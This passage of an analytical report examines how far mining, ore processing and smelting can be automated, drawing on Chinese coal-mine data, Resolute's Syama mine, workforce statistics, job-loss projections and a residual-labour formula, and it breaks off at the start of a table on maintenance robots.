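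In Australia, this has moved two miners from each crew to a control room on the surface, while most of the crew remains underground in less dangerous places. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that CSIRO, the national science agency, puts the productivity gain at 5–10%. People still replace worn cutting teeth, break up large lumps and deal with unstable roof. Other crews dig the tunnels on either side of the next block of coal. When the shearer reaches the end of a block, workers dismantle the whole system and rebuild it elsewhere, which can take weeks.

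China has the largest programme to reduce the number of people at the coal face. At the end of 2025 it had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines, with more than 65% of national coal capacity, according to Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026). The national coal industry plan aims for 75% by 2030, according to the Hunan provincial government.

A mine can be classed as intelligent while many miners still work underground. Guizhou, a south-western province, has three grades of intelligent mine. For the lowest grade, the provincial government's *贵州省智能煤矿评定办法（2024版）* (2024) requires inspectors to assess production at only one coal face or one tunnelling face, along with support systems such as ventilation and drainage in one part of the mine. The highest grade requires one coal face and two tunnelling faces. The 65% is therefore the capacity of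 mines with some approved automation, and is a poor guide to how much coal China produces without workers at the face.

In 2024, seven Chinese government departments issued national guidelines with targets for 2026. Intelligent mines should account for at least 60% of capacity, but only 30% of working faces need to be intelligent, and smart equipment or robots should replace people in 30% of dangerous or strenuous coal-mine jobs. Another target is for intelligent faces to be in regular operation at least 80% of the time, which suggests that some mines install the equipment and then leave it off. In a draft notice, the Xinjiang regional authorities acknowledge that key systems are still immature and tell mines not to build projects just to pass inspections.

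Progress at the faces themselves looks modest. Sxcoal's *China's coal mining smart transformation still in early stage; further development needed* reports 1,806 intelligent faces at 907 mines, with an average gain of 20% in output per worker. It dates the count to November 2025, but its capacity share of just over 50% suggests an earlier date. That gain in output cuts the labour needed per tonne of coal by about 17%. The mines have invested heavily in sensors, but automatic decision-making and execution have advanced slowly.

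At Jinjie, a mine in Shaanxi province, one button starts the shearer at the face, but workers press it underground after a ride of about 40 minutes from the surface, according to China Energy News (中国能源报). Zhang Weilan (2026), in *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines*, reports that industry observers now want robots for jobs including tunnelling, roof support and blasting. One Chinese robot company is already working on rock drilling, loading explosives and installing supports.

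Official headcounts also need some caution, because a mine can report far fewer workers than it has. When gas exploded at the Liushenyu mine in May 2026 and killed at least 82 people, records showed 124 workers underground, but rescuers established that 247 had gone in. More than 100 had no electronic location card, according to Caixin Global's *China mine blast exposes illegal labor, untaxed coal trade* (2026). Liushenyu is not known to have been an intelligent mine, so the case is not evidence of how well automation works.

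### Syama

Few companies have tried to automate as much of an underground mine at once as Resolute Mining, the Australian owner of Syama. Under its 2018 plan, Sandvik would supply driverless trucks, automated loaders, drill rigs and control software, and maintain the machines. The mine would produce 2.4 million tonnes of ore a year by sublevel caving, in which crews blast the ore in slices from the top down and loaders remove it through a regular grid of tunnels. The loaders make short, repeated trips, which suit automation.

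Resolute expected an all-in sustaining cost (the gold industry's broad measure of running costs) of US$746 per ounce over the life of the mine, down from US$881 in its previous plan, which used manually operated machines. Automation accounted for only part of the saving, since the new plan also included a better power station and a larger ore reserve. Freight News' *Autonomous mining operation quantifies productivity gains* reports that the chief executive promised ore would reach the surface "without ever being manually handled".

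Parts of the system worked well. By February 2020, software was filling loader buckets without human help about 70% of the time, up from 40% at first. The trucks navigated by laser underground and by satellite on the surface. The drills covered 21% more metres, and the mine no longer had to evacuate for blasting. These results come from a conference talk by Resolute's project director, reported in Mining Magazine's *Syama's automation surge*.

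Resolute Mining's *Resolute set for strong cash generation* (2020) reports that at the end of 2019 the company was still running trials of the truck system and gradually raising its speed. The underground mine produced 1.29 million tonnes that year, just over half the planned annual rate.

By then the processing plant had a bigger problem with its cracked roaster. Much of Syama's gold is locked inside sulphide minerals, so the plant heats the concentrate in the roaster to drive off the sulphur before dissolving the gold. In early October 2019, staff found a crack in the roaster's steel shell and shut it down. Workers cut and welded new 10 mm steel plate over the crack, repaired three smaller cracks and installed new heat-resistant lining, which had to dry as the roaster slowly heated up. The plant did not feed concentrate into the roaster again until 19 December.

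For those ten weeks or so, the plant routed older stockpiled ore around the roaster. Gold recovery in the sulphide circuit fell from 79% in the previous quarter to 55%. The mine paused its increase in production, and 440,000 tonnes of ore piled up on the surface, enough to feed the plant for more than two months.

The circuit's cost for the quarter reached US$3,432 per ounce, more than four times the planned figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the plan gave an average over many years and the mine was still starting up. The crack caused only part of the increase. The cost had already risen from A$1,799 to A$4,197 per ounce in the quarter before anyone found the crack, and the shutdown took it to A$5,013.

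Syama's later troubles also came from outside the automated part of the mine, so better loaders and trucks would not have solved them. In the third quarter of 2020, Resolute's total gold output fell by 19%, mainly because of industrial action at Syama, according to Resolute Mining's *Quarterly Activities Report* (2020). In 2026, conflict in Mali temporarily disrupted the supply of explosives, and dangerous roads delayed equipment for one of the pits.

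### How long machines work alone underground

People regularly have to leave a mine's tunnels. After a blast, nobody can return until fans have removed the gas, and at shift change one crew leaves before the next enters. These clearances stop production in a conventional mine for several hours a day. Automated machines can keep working, so these periods are a natural test of how long the machines can run with nobody nearby.

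Kensington, a gold mine in Alaska, has moved as many as 42 buckets of ore during a three-hour shift change, with no other work going on underground, according to *We also chose Sandvik because they had the systems ready to go*, an article in Sandvik's customer magazine. That is one bucket every 4.3 minutes, and it is the mine's best result, not its average. The loader may still have needed an operator, because a person on the surface normally fills the buckets of these machines by remote control.

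Syama's figure of 70% gives a rough idea of how long a loader could work by itself in 2020. If seven bucket-filling attempts in ten succeed, every failure needs a person, and failures are independent, the loader would fill 2.3 buckets on average before it needed help. Its chance of filling 42 in a row would be about one in three million, and it would need a success rate of 98.4% to have an even chance of doing so. A real loader can often back out and try again, which would improve the odds considerably. An AI could also take over the remote controls when the loader failed.

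Other interruptions are harder to handle remotely. Pettersson and Raschperger (2024), in *Real life simulations in target environment*, simulated six automated loaders using maps, routes and logs from working mines. Pettersson works for Epiroc, which makes such loaders. In the simulation, short stops took up 96 seconds an hour for network faults and 110 seconds for problems such as dirty sensors and lost position. Together they cut output by 5.7%, which is the share of each hour that the loaders stood still.

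A single boulder did more damage in the simulation, blocking one loading point an hour into a ten-hour shift. In one version, the mine closed off that tunnel so that people could go in, and the loader there did no more work that shift, which cut output by about 3,000 tonnes, or 16%. In the other, a remotely operated rock breaker already inside the automated area cleared the boulder in 40 minutes, including travel. The loader collected ore from another point in the meantime, and only 110 tonnes were lost. Much of the gap comes from assuming that the first loader would stay idle for almost nine hours, but having the right machine inside the tunnels still clearly makes a big difference.

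A rock breaker cannot replace a burst hose, so mechanics have to enter the mine or bring the broken machine out. A loader that breaks down in a narrow tunnel may also block everything behind it. In his 2026 talk, Wimal describes machines that would drive themselves to a service bay when they needed maintenance, and robots there that would swap their worn modules. The slide labels these ideas "Not products yet".

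Fuel is another limit, although Syama's main loaders run on electricity from a trailing cable, so they do not stop to refuel. The machines also eventually run out of broken ore, and somebody has to load explosives for the next blast.

Clearance periods cannot show how long the machines would run without crews on site, because crews return after a few hours and clean, refuel and repair them. The evidence therefore supports running times of hours at most, with somebody operating the machines remotely, and gives no reason to expect them to last for weeks.

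### What a concentrator does automatically

In a concentrator, computers make most of the minute-by-minute adjustments through control loops. In a flotation tank, for example, a sensor measures the level of the pulp (the mixture of ground ore and water), a controller compares it with a target, and a valve opens or closes to reduce the difference. Other loops control the flow of water, the speed of pumps and the dose of each chemical.

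Supervisory software then adjusts the targets. This is difficult in a grinding mill because low motor power can mean either that the mill needs more ore or that it already has far too much. The motor draws more power as the rotating drum fills with ore, but an overfull drum tumbles its contents less effectively, so the power falls again. The software distinguishes the two cases by also measuring the mill's weight, or sometimes its sound.

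In flotation, X-ray analysers measure the copper in the pulp every few minutes, and cameras track the movement of the froth. Control software uses both to adjust the air supply, the depth of the froth and the chemicals.

A control-room operator makes the decisions this leaves open. If harder ore arrives, the operator can feed the mill more slowly or accept a coarser grind that loses more copper. If a reading looks odd, the operator decides whether the process or the sensor has gone wrong, and may send somebody to look. The operator also judges whether a vibrating pump will last until the next planned shutdown, and restarts the plant in the right order after a power cut. As with the control-room work for driverless trucks, a capable AI could probably do most of this, but it would still need somebody to inspect the equipment in person.

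### What people still do by hand

The table lists some of the main manual jobs in concentrators and smelters. The intervals are rough, and abrasive ore can shorten them considerably.

| Job | Typical interval | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Tap a smelting furnace | Several times a day | The furnace fills and cannot take more feed |
| Take and check samples | Every shift | Analysers drift and the plant loses more metal |
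| Clear blocked chutes, screens and pipes | Days to weeks | Material backs up or spills |
| Change screen panels | Weeks to months | Coarse rock gets through and damages pumps |
| Rebuild slurry pumps | Weeks to months | The standby pumps wear out too |
| Reline a grinding mill | Several months to a year | Rock wears through to the mill's shell |

Sampling is the easiest of these to automate. Mechanical samplers can take a small amount from a moving stream, and some laboratories use robots to prepare and analyse the samples. Clearing blockages is harder to automate because they vary much more. Wet clay may stick in a chute, scrap steel may jam a crusher, or wood may clog a screen. A worker has to find the cause and decide whether to clear it with a hose, a bar or a crane. Sometimes the worker must first isolate the power and remove a cover.

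Pumps are more predictable. Plants usually install two side by side for important duties, so the control system can switch to the second when the first wears out. The plant can then run for weeks or months before a mechanic has to open the worn pump and replace its heavy metal or rubber parts.

The mill has to stop for relining. The crew locks the drum in place, loosens the bolts from outside and knocks the worn steel plates inwards. A mechanical arm then lifts in new plates, some weighing several tonnes, while workers line them up and bolt them on. The job often takes several days. Companies are testing robots for parts of it.

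A well-maintained concentrator might run for days with nobody on the plant floor if an AI or a person ran the controls, though published tests of this are hard to find. A blockage or a spill would most likely be what stopped it. A person with a hose routinely clears these, but either could shut down a whole line if left alone.

### Smelters and refineries

Furnaces need attention much more often. In a common kind of copper smelter, burners blow dried concentrate and oxygen-rich air into the furnace, where sulphur in the concentrate burns and supplies much of the heat. The molten material settles into two layers, with slag on top and matte, an impure copper sulphide, underneath. Automatic systems control the mixture of concentrate and oxygen and can keep the temperature fairly steady.

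To remove a layer, workers tap the furnace. They drill through a clay plug in its wall, sometimes burning through the last part with an oxygen lance, and let the liquid run along a channel into a ladle or the next furnace. A machine then forces fresh clay into the hole. At newer smelters, workers can drill and plug the hole by remote control, but people still clean hardened material from the channels and repair the brickwork around the hole.

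Furnaces are harder to stop and restart than trucks, which can stand in a pit for a week and drive off again. If a furnace cools, its contents solidify, and workers may have to break them out before it can restart. Aluminium smelting needs a continuous electric current, and a power cut of roughly four or five hours can freeze the metal in the cells. An AI without human help would have to keep these plants supplied at all times or build ones that tolerate interruptions.

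Smelters also depend on other plants nearby. The gas from a copper furnace contains so much sulphur that most smelters turn the sulphur into sulphuric acid. If nobody collects the acid, the tanks fill and the smelter has to stop or release the gas. An AI with no people to protect might release the gas, although it would corrode nearby equipment.

Copper refining is slower-paced, since the plates hang in acid baths for days or weeks. Automated cranes carry the plates, and machines strip off the finished metal. Lumps of copper can grow between two plates and cause a short circuit. Infrared cameras can find the resulting hot spots, but a worker often still has to walk along the tanks and clear the short circuits.

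### How many people a plant needs

Companies usually publish staff numbers for a whole mine, so the plant's labour per tonne has to be estimated. The estimate here is for a concentrator that processes 100,000 tonnes of ore a day with an assumed staff of 300: 100 operators in four crews of 25, 150 maintenance workers, and 50 people in laboratories, engineering and management. At the 185 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper used earlier, the plant produces enough concentrate for about 197,000 tonnes of copper a year. That comes to 1.5 workers per thousand tonnes of copper.

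A smelter and refinery might add about three more workers per thousand tonnes of annual output. At 1,800 working hours a year, the total is about eight hours of labour for each tonne of copper, not counting the mine. These staff numbers are assumed, and the figure for a particular plant could easily be half or double. They also leave out the contractors who travel between plants to reline mills and rebuild furnaces.

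How workers are divided among tasks matters more than how many there are. If three of the 25 operators on each shift work in the control room, replacing all the control room operators removes 12 jobs out of 300, or 4%. Decades of process control have already eliminated most of the labour that software alone can replace.

### From leading mines to ordinary ones

Syama showed that trucks could drive themselves from deep underground to the surface, and Northparkes showed that loaders could work round the clock without drivers on board. But both are flagship mines. Resolute designed Syama's underground mine around automation, and the companies behind such projects chose sites that suited automation.

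Older mines can be hard to automate because their tunnels may be too narrow, their passing places and ore passes may be in the wrong positions for automated traffic, and their networks may be too weak (Wimal, 2025). Even successful automation can be partial. At one mine Wimal described, driverless trucks were already bringing ore up the access ramp, but full automation of the ramp was still a long-term goal. Small mines must also spread the cost of a network and a control room over fewer tonnes.

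An AI that needed metal could concentrate on the largest and most suitable deposits and design new mines for machines from the start, rather than convert every old mine. The difficulty of automating ordinary mines is therefore less of an obstacle. But somebody would have to build the new mines, and tunnelling, roof support and installation are among the least automated jobs underground.

At the other extreme, some mines have almost no machinery. Around 45 million people worldwide work in small-scale mining, much of it done by hand. Miners dig pits and narrow shafts with picks and shovels, follow the richest ore and haul it up in sacks. They then wash it or crush it in small mills. Gold miners often use mercury to collect the gold. Traders buy the product and mix it with material from other sources, so a manufacturer may not know that its metal came from a hand-dug pit.

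Hand miners supply roughly a fifth of the world's newly mined gold. Estimates of their share of tantalum, which is used in electronic components called capacitors, run from about a quarter to more than half, with much of it from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. Congo also produces most of the world's cobalt. Hand miners have dug between a few per cent and perhaps 30% of it, because more people dig when the price is high.

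This supply would end as soon as the miners stopped work. Automating each pit would make little sense, because many of the deposits are too small and irregular to repay the cost of machinery. Larger mines could replace the lost gold and cobalt fairly easily, since most of both metals already comes from industrial operations. Tantalum would be harder to replace because it has few industrial sources, and some of those produce it as a by-product of lithium or tin.

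## Workforce statistics: who still works at an automated mine

Governments count the workers in industrial mines and record their jobs. Their staffing tables give the share of workers doing each task, so they can be used to estimate residual labour, the work left for people after automation.

### How mine labour divides by task

American metal mines employed 42,530 people in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' staffing table *NAICS 212200*. The version below regroups the Bureau's occupations by task. It counts electricians and welders as maintenance workers, though the Bureau lists electricians under construction and welders under production.

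| Task | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving trucks, as listed | 1,160 | 2.7% |
| Operating other equipment | 13,580 | 31.9% |
| Drilling and blasting | 560 | 1.3% |
| Supervision, labouring and other site work | 3,780 | 8.9% |
| Processing | 3,220 | 7.6% |
| Maintenance | 9,680 | 22.8% |
| Engineering, science and computing | 4,450 | 10.5% |
| Management and administration | 4,530 | 10.7% |
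| Other transport, security and services | 1,510 | 3.6% |

The figure for truck drivers is almost certainly too low. The Bureau has no separate category for haul truck drivers, so many of them must be in other rows. The largest occupation in its list is "continuous mining machine operators", with 6,980 people. A continuous miner cuts soft material such as coal, and few metal mines need one. Employers probably put various equipment operators in that category, including some who drive trucks. The combined share for driving, other equipment, drilling and blasting is 36%, which is more reliable than the separate figures.

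Maintenance workers are easier to identify, and they hold almost a quarter of the jobs. Mechanics for mobile heavy equipment alone make up 8% of the workforce. Roughly another fifth of workers do engineering, scientific or office work, much of it at a screen.

Coal mines have their own specialised jobs, such as roof bolting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1,440 roof bolters, who hold 3.4% of American coal-mining jobs. The three largest coal-mining occupations are mining machine operators, a mixed group of other extraction workers that includes roof bolters, and supervisors, according to Data USA's *Coal mining*.

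Australia has automated more of its haulage than most countries, but the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia still ranks truck drivers as the country's fifth-largest mining occupation. Drillers, miners and shot firers (the people who set off explosives) rank first, metal fitters and machinists second, electricians fourth and welding trades tenth. There may be more drivers than the ranking shows, since some people who drive trucks at mines probably count as miners.

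The jobs that Australian mines struggle to fill are mostly skilled. In 2023 AUSMASA, an industry body that plans training for miners and mechanics, listed 12 of the 20 largest operational occupations as short of workers. Almost all 12 require a trade qualification or a degree. Haul-truck driving, the job that mines have automated most, takes much less training than a fitter's trade, so it is one of the easier jobs to recruit for.

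### Who the statistics leave out

Statisticians usually count workers by industry, so who gets counted depends on how they define the industry. American statistics put contractors who drill or blast for a metal mine under a separate code for mining support, which is one reason drilling and blasting look so small above. AUSMASA's definition of mining includes exploration and support services, so its total of about 265,000 operational workers should include contract drillers. Neither count would normally include a mechanic employed by a truck manufacturer or a cook employed by a catering company, even if both spend every working day at a mine.

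Workforce estimates also vary with the counting method. The Bureau's figure for roof bolters implies about 42,000 coal miners in 2023, whereas Data USA gives 49,796 for 2024. The Bureau asks employers, while Data USA uses a household survey in which people name their own industry. The difference in method probably explains more of the gap than hiring does.

Western Australia has two official counts of its mining workforce. Its mines had 141,531 full-time-equivalent workers on site in the 2025–26 financial year, according to the state Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Economic indicators* (2026). This count evidently includes construction crews, because the department attributes a fall in lithium jobs partly to the completion of new mines. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Industry Profile Western Australia* (2026) gives a figure of 152,300 people for February 2026. That figure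 also covers oil and gas and should include staff in city offices, but it would normally exclude employees of construction companies, who count as construction workers.

A fall in on-site employment could overstate the labour that automation saves. When a driver moves from a cab in the Pilbara to a control room in Perth, the on-site count may fall by one even though the same person still works for the mine.

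A mine's permanent staff can also be a minority of the people living there. Thomas's *Automation and FIFO* repeats a report that robots in the laboratories and warehouses at Gudai-Darri, a Rio Tinto iron-ore mine, created 600 permanent jobs. The mine opened in the same year as the reported jobs, 2022, so the 600 are more likely to be the permanent staff of the whole mine. The mine's village houses more than 2,000 fly-in fly-out workers, who typically live on site for two weeks and then go home for one. Many of those outside the permanent staff are probably contractors or construction workers.

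Housing and transporting mine workers also takes a lot of labour. Rio Tinto houses 11,000 fly-in fly-out workers in Western Australia, for a total of 3.5 million nights a year, and they need cooks, cleaners, laundry workers and pilots. An AI with no workers to house would need none of them, so leaving camp staff out of the statistics matters little to whether an AI could mine without human labour.

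Leaving out suppliers is more serious, because machines would still need tyres, explosives and spare parts. *Mining a Mirage* (Cosbey, Mann and colleagues, 2016) estimates suppliers' jobs for two companies that provided confidential data. One company's three mines, in an unnamed high-income country, had 1,457 employees and supported another 1,931 jobs at suppliers. The other company's mine, in a lower-middle-income country, had 2,550 employees and supported 2,550 supplier jobs. These figures understate how many people each mine depended on, because the mines' headcounts leave out contractors and the supplier estimates cover only suppliers in the same country. The second mine spent nearly four times as much on foreign goods and services as on domestic ones.

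### Before and after at single mines

The best evidence of how automation affects a workforce would be one mine's headcount and output before and after it automated, but mining companies seldom publish these figures. In *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, Evans describes Newmont's Boddington gold mine, where many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room. Others left because they did not want to retrain. Evans gives no numbers for either group, so the account shows that some jobs changed but not how many disappeared.

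Roy Hill finished automating its 78 trucks in late 2025. At four or five drivers per truck, the manned fleet would have needed about 350 drivers. If controllers and map builders replace them at the ratio given earlier, a 92% cut, about 28 people would do the remaining work. By this rough estimate, automation would have eliminated about 320 jobs, minus however many technician jobs the mine added to look after the new sensors and radio network.

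For trains, Cosbey and colleagues cite a 2012 newspaper report that Rio Tinto's automation plans could eliminate up to 500 jobs, including those of drivers and support staff. The estimate was made years before the driverless trains entered service, so it is not a before-and-after count either.

Rio Tinto is also the clearest example of how much labour remains after haulage is automated. More than 90% of its truck fleet in the Pilbara is autonomous, according to Evans, but the company still flies thousands of people to its mines.

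### Employment in Western Australia

Mining employment in Western Australia has grown alongside its driverless fleet. On-site employment rose for the eighth year running in 2024, to 135,693 full-time equivalents, according to Resources Review's *Mining jobs soar in WA amid talent gaps*. It rose 0.7% to 136,709 in 2025, then reached another record of 141,531 in 2025–26. GlobalData's count of Australia's driverless trucks, many of which work in the state, grew by 10% in the year to July 2025.

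Driverless trucks do reduce the need for workers, and the estimate for Roy Hill can be scaled up to the whole of Australia. The country had 1,024 driverless trucks in July 2025, and manned trucks would have needed about 4,600 drivers. After allowing for controllers and builders, automation had removed the need for about 4,200 workers, equal to 3% of on-site mining jobs in Western Australia. That is an upper limit for the state, since some of the trucks work elsewhere and GlobalData's count includes some that may still have a driver.

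Changes in the demand for metals can easily hide an effect of that size. Gold mines in Western Australia added more than 6,700 jobs in 2025–26, more than driverless trucks had made unnecessary across Australia since their introduction. That year, lithium mining lost 1,500 jobs and nickel mining more than 1,250, mainly because companies finished building mines or suspended them.

Separating the effects of automation from those of growth requires measuring labour per tonne. For any one metal, employment equals output times the labour needed per tonne, plus the people building new mines.

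Iron-ore mines are the best place to measure how much labour an automated mine still needs, because most of Western Australia's driverless trucks carry iron ore. The state produced 864 million tonnes of it in 2024–25, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Statistics Digest reveals Western Australia’s strong resources sector amid market challenges*. Iron-ore mines had about 65,600 workers on site that year, or one for every 13,200 tonnes. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, a tonne took about eight minutes of labour. The earlier estimate for processing copper was eight hours per tonne of metal, but iron ore is far richer and companies usually ship it after little more than crushing and sorting.

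Those eight minutes do not seem to be shrinking. Resources Review reports that iron-ore employment rose by 4,500 in 2024, or about 7%. Output can hardly have risen that fast, because the department describes even the 2024–25 total as only near the record. The on-site workforce per tonne therefore probably rose, even though this is one of the world's most heavily automated mining regions. The Western Australian Government's *WA’s world-leading resources sector continues to drive economy* reports that output reached an all-time high in 2025. But employment rose by another 3% in 2025–26, so output would have to reach about 890 million tonnes that year to keep labour per tonne level.

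Construction probably explains much of this. The department attributes the recent growth in iron-ore jobs to new projects and expansions. Rio Tinto and BHP are also both building "sustaining projects", which replace pits that are running out. These need a lot of workers but add little or nothing to total output. Pits also tend to get deeper as they age, so trucks move more waste over longer distances for each tonne of ore. Labour per tonne of ore is therefore a poor measure of how well the trucks perform.

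An AI that needed a steady supply of metal would also have to keep building mines as old ones ran out, and driverless trucks do only a small part of that work.

### Projections of job losses

Cosbey and colleagues wanted to know how much money and employment host countries would lose if mines automated. They had little research to draw on, and used two earlier estimates. McNab, Onate and colleagues (2013) suggested in *The Social Dimensions of Autonomous and Remote Operations* that fully autonomous equipment would cut the workforce of a typical open-cut iron-ore mine by 30–40%. The consulting firm Accenture suggested in 2010 that automating trucks, bulldozers and drills could cut the number of operators in open pits by up to 75%.

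From these, Cosbey and colleagues built scenarios with cuts of 30%, 50% and 70%, and applied them to the payrolls of their four mines.

| Mines | Employees in 2014 | After a 30% cut | After a 50% cut | After a 70% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a high-income country | 1,457 | 1,020 | 729 | 437 |
| One in a lower-middle-income country | 2,550 | 1,785 | 1,275 | 765 |

Including jobs at suppliers, the losses came to between 1,016 and 2,372 in the high-income country and between 1,530 and 3,570 in the other. The estimates of supplier losses are probably too high because the method assumes that each mining job supports a fixed number of jobs elsewhere. Cosbey and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio should fall when a mine uses less labour to do the same work.

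A bigger problem with the 70% scenario is that Accenture's 75% refers only to operators, but the scenario applies a similar cut to everybody on the payroll, including mechanics and accountants. If operators make up 36% of the workforce, as in the American table, losing 75% of them cuts the total by 27%, which is close to the bottom of McNab and colleagues' range. Cosbey and colleagues write that drilling, blasting and driving trucks and trains typically account for over 70% of mine employment, which would make the scenario more plausible. But the American share is only about half that, even with all the other equipment operators included.

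They expected the technologies to be deployed fastest within 10 to 15 years, or between 2026 and 2031. Driverless trucks are spreading rapidly in China, consistent with this projection, but slowly elsewhere, and they are still a small minority of the world's mine trucks. The projection was right that haulage would be one of the first tasks where automation affected jobs. Whether a fully equipped mine loses 30% of its workers remains unclear without headcounts from converted mines. Western Australia's total headcount can't answer this because the scenarios hold each mine's output constant.

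McNab and colleagues also predicted that autonomous machines would reduce the number of extra jobs a growing industry creates, without reducing the number of existing ones. This has held up well so far. In Western Australia, employment reached a record while mines avoided hiring several thousand drivers.

Evans, writing in 2026, credits AUSMASA with a forecast that the numbers of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters will fall by more than 10% by 2028. Cisco's *How will the demand for mining workers evolve over the next decade* makes an almost identical forecast, based on which tasks machines could do, such as physical work and handling routine data. It looks ten years ahead and ends in 2028, so it probably dates from about 2018. Readers of Evans might therefore expect the fall to take two years, when the original forecast seems to have allowed ten. Nearly nine in ten of the drivers would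 still be in work after a 10% fall.

Recent forecasts mostly predict growth:

- AusIMM's *The role of the resources sector in harnessing and developing STEM capability* (2026) expects Australian mining employment to grow by 8.6% in the ten years to 2035.
- Australian Mining Review's *Profits up, jobs down* (2026) reports a forecast by the employers' association AREEA that 96 planned projects will need 22,279 new workers once they are running. This is its weakest five-year outlook in more than half a decade.

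AREEA's figure adds up the jobs at new projects without subtracting those lost at existing mines, so it is not a forecast of net employment. Recruiters and suppliers tend to expect a smaller workforce eventually. One recruitment executive told Thomas that fly-in fly-out jobs would decline in the long term, while a logistics executive said that many mines now in planning are still expected to have thousands of workers on site.

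### Calculating residual labour

A simple formula shows why automating one task has a limited effect on the total. Suppose a mine has *N* workers, that task *i* takes up a share *sᵢ* of them, and that machines can do a fraction *aᵢ* of that task. The number of workers still needed is:

*R = N × Σ sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)*

The table applies this to an imaginary open-pit mine with 1,000 workers. The starting numbers loosely follow the American figures, but with more truck drivers, as a large open pit would have.

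| Task | Workers now | Haulage automated | All deployed technology | Plus half of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | 200 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Other equipment operation | 150 | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Drilling and blasting | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Processing | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Maintenance | 250 | 250 | 230 | 125 |
| Engineering and administration | 250 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **816** | **651** | **546** |

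Automating haulage removes 92% of the driving work, or 184 jobs, but the number of jobs depends on how many drivers the mine had. If drivers made up only 2.7% of the workforce, as the American table implies, the same automation would remove 25 jobs.

The next column adds all the technology that leading mines now use, on the assumption that machines do 40% of other equipment operation, half of drilling and blasting, another 10% of processing and 20% of engineering and office work. The figure for maintenance is 8%, which is the saving in maintenance costs that Cosbey and colleagues quote for driverless vehicles. Apart from haulage, these fractions are little more than informed guesses. They give a total cut of 35%, in the middle of McNab and colleagues' range, but this is weak confirmation because other guesses would have been just as defensible.

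The last column supposes that robots could do half the maintenance, which no mine has yet shown. Even then, the mine needs 546 people.

An AI running the mine could do much more of the office work than the table assumes. If it took over all of the engineering and administration except for 30 jobs that need somebody on site, such as guarding the mine or setting up survey equipment, the total would fall from 546 to 376. Maintenance would then make up a third of the remaining labour, even after robots had taken over half of the maintenance work.

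As other tasks approach full automation, the least automated task comes to account for most of the remaining jobs. If machines did half of the maintenance and 99% of everything else, the mine would need about 133 people, 125 of them in maintenance. Raising the automated share of all the other tasks from 99% to 99.9% would eliminate about seven jobs, while raising that of maintenance from 50% to 60% would eliminate 25.

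If no maintenance were automated, the mine would always need its 250 maintenance workers, so output per worker could rise at most fourfold. This is the same relationship as Amdahl's law in computing, where the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the speedup from extra processors.

The formula leaves out the work that automation creates. Driverless trucks need people to clean sensors, repair radio masts and update software. If the example mine hired 20 technicians for this, automating haulage would leave it with 836 workers instead of 816. The formula also treats the tasks as independent, although a mine with fewer people would need fewer supervisors and payroll clerks.

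### Small jobs that can stop a mine

Labour shares help estimate wage bills, but they do not measure how much a mine depends on each task. American metal mines employ 170 explosives workers, or 0.4% of the workforce. At that rate, the 1,000-worker mine would have four. If machines did every other job, the formula would give a residual labour of 0.4%, but a hard-rock mine with nobody to load explosives would stop producing ore once it had used up the rock already blasted.

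Some essential jobs employ even fewer people. The Bureau counts 60 tyre repairers in the American metal-mining industry, about 0.1% of its workers, though contractors probably also do much of this work. AUSMASA says mines have trouble recruiting belt splicers, who join the ends of conveyor belts. There are too few splicers for the job to rank among the 20 largest occupations, but a torn belt can cut off the ore supply to a whole plant.

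Annual averages also don't show how many people a mine needs at once. Shutdowns, when a plant stops for major repairs, bring in large crews for a few days or weeks. Averaged over a year, these crews add little to the headcount, and if they work for contractors, they may not appear in the mine's figures. Thomas says people will keep doing shutdown work for some time, as well as installing pipes, ventilation and electrical systems underground.

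Other jobs exist only because the mine employs people. American metal mines employ about 1,000 people in personnel management, training, payroll, workplace safety and childcare, almost six times as many as handle explosives. A mine without people could drop all of these jobs, but a person or machine would still have to load the explosives.

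## Trials of robots that do maintenance

Maintenance workers hold almost a quarter of the jobs at American metal mines, and driverless trucks still need repairs. Robots have taken over a few maintenance tasks whose steps are always the same, such as refuelling, but mechanics do nearly everything else. General-purpose robots improved quickly in the second half of 2026, but published trials of one repairing a mining machine are hard to find.

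### What mine maintenance consists of

Maintenance starts with inspection. Workers walk beside conveyors listening for noisy rollers, look for leaks and cracks on trucks, and send oil samples to a laboratory, where metal particles can reveal a worn bearing. Permanent sensors do a growing share of this work.

Lubrication is already largely automatic on big machines, which often carry a pump that sends grease to the joints at set intervals. Somebody still has to refill the pump, change the oil and filters, and notice when a grease line breaks.

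Planned replacement covers parts that wear out at a fairly steady rate, such as tyres, shovel teeth and mill liners. The crew knows in advance which part it will change, so it can have the crane and new part ready. In breakdown repair, the mechanic starts with only a symptom, such as a slow boom or a warning light, and has to find the cause.

When an engine or a wheel motor nears the end of its planned life, the mine fits a replacement and sends the old one to a workshop to be rebuilt. Technicians there take it apart, clean and measure the parts, machine the worn surfaces, replace any parts they cannot save, and test the rebuilt unit under load.

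Breakdowns are the hardest of these to automate. When a hydraulic hose bursts on an excavator, for example, the mechanic lowers the bucket to the ground, shuts off the power and releases the trapped pressure. By then oil has run over a dozen other hoses, so the mechanic has to wipe them down to find the split, which may be behind a steel guard. If the guard's bolts have seized, the mechanic might try a longer wrench, then heat, then a grinder, while judging by feel whether a bolt is about to turn or snap.

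The new hose has to match the old one's length, diameter, pressure rating and end fittings. It may be stiff and heavy, and the mechanic may have to lie on top of the machine and push the hose through a gap with one arm. Any grit that gets into the open line can ruin a pump. After tightening the fittings, the mechanic refills the oil, runs the machine and checks for leaks. The mechanic should also work out why the old hose failed, because the new one will burst in the same place if the cause was rubbing against a bracket.

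A robot arm in a laboratory could probably make most of these movements one at a time. But the right sequence depends on the machine and the fault, and a mistake such as snapping a bolt creates a second repair job.

### Robots for single tasks

Most of the robots that mines have tried do refuelling, planned replacement or inspection. The table gives the position for five tasks.

| Task | What the machine does | What people still do | Regular use |
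|---|---|---|---|
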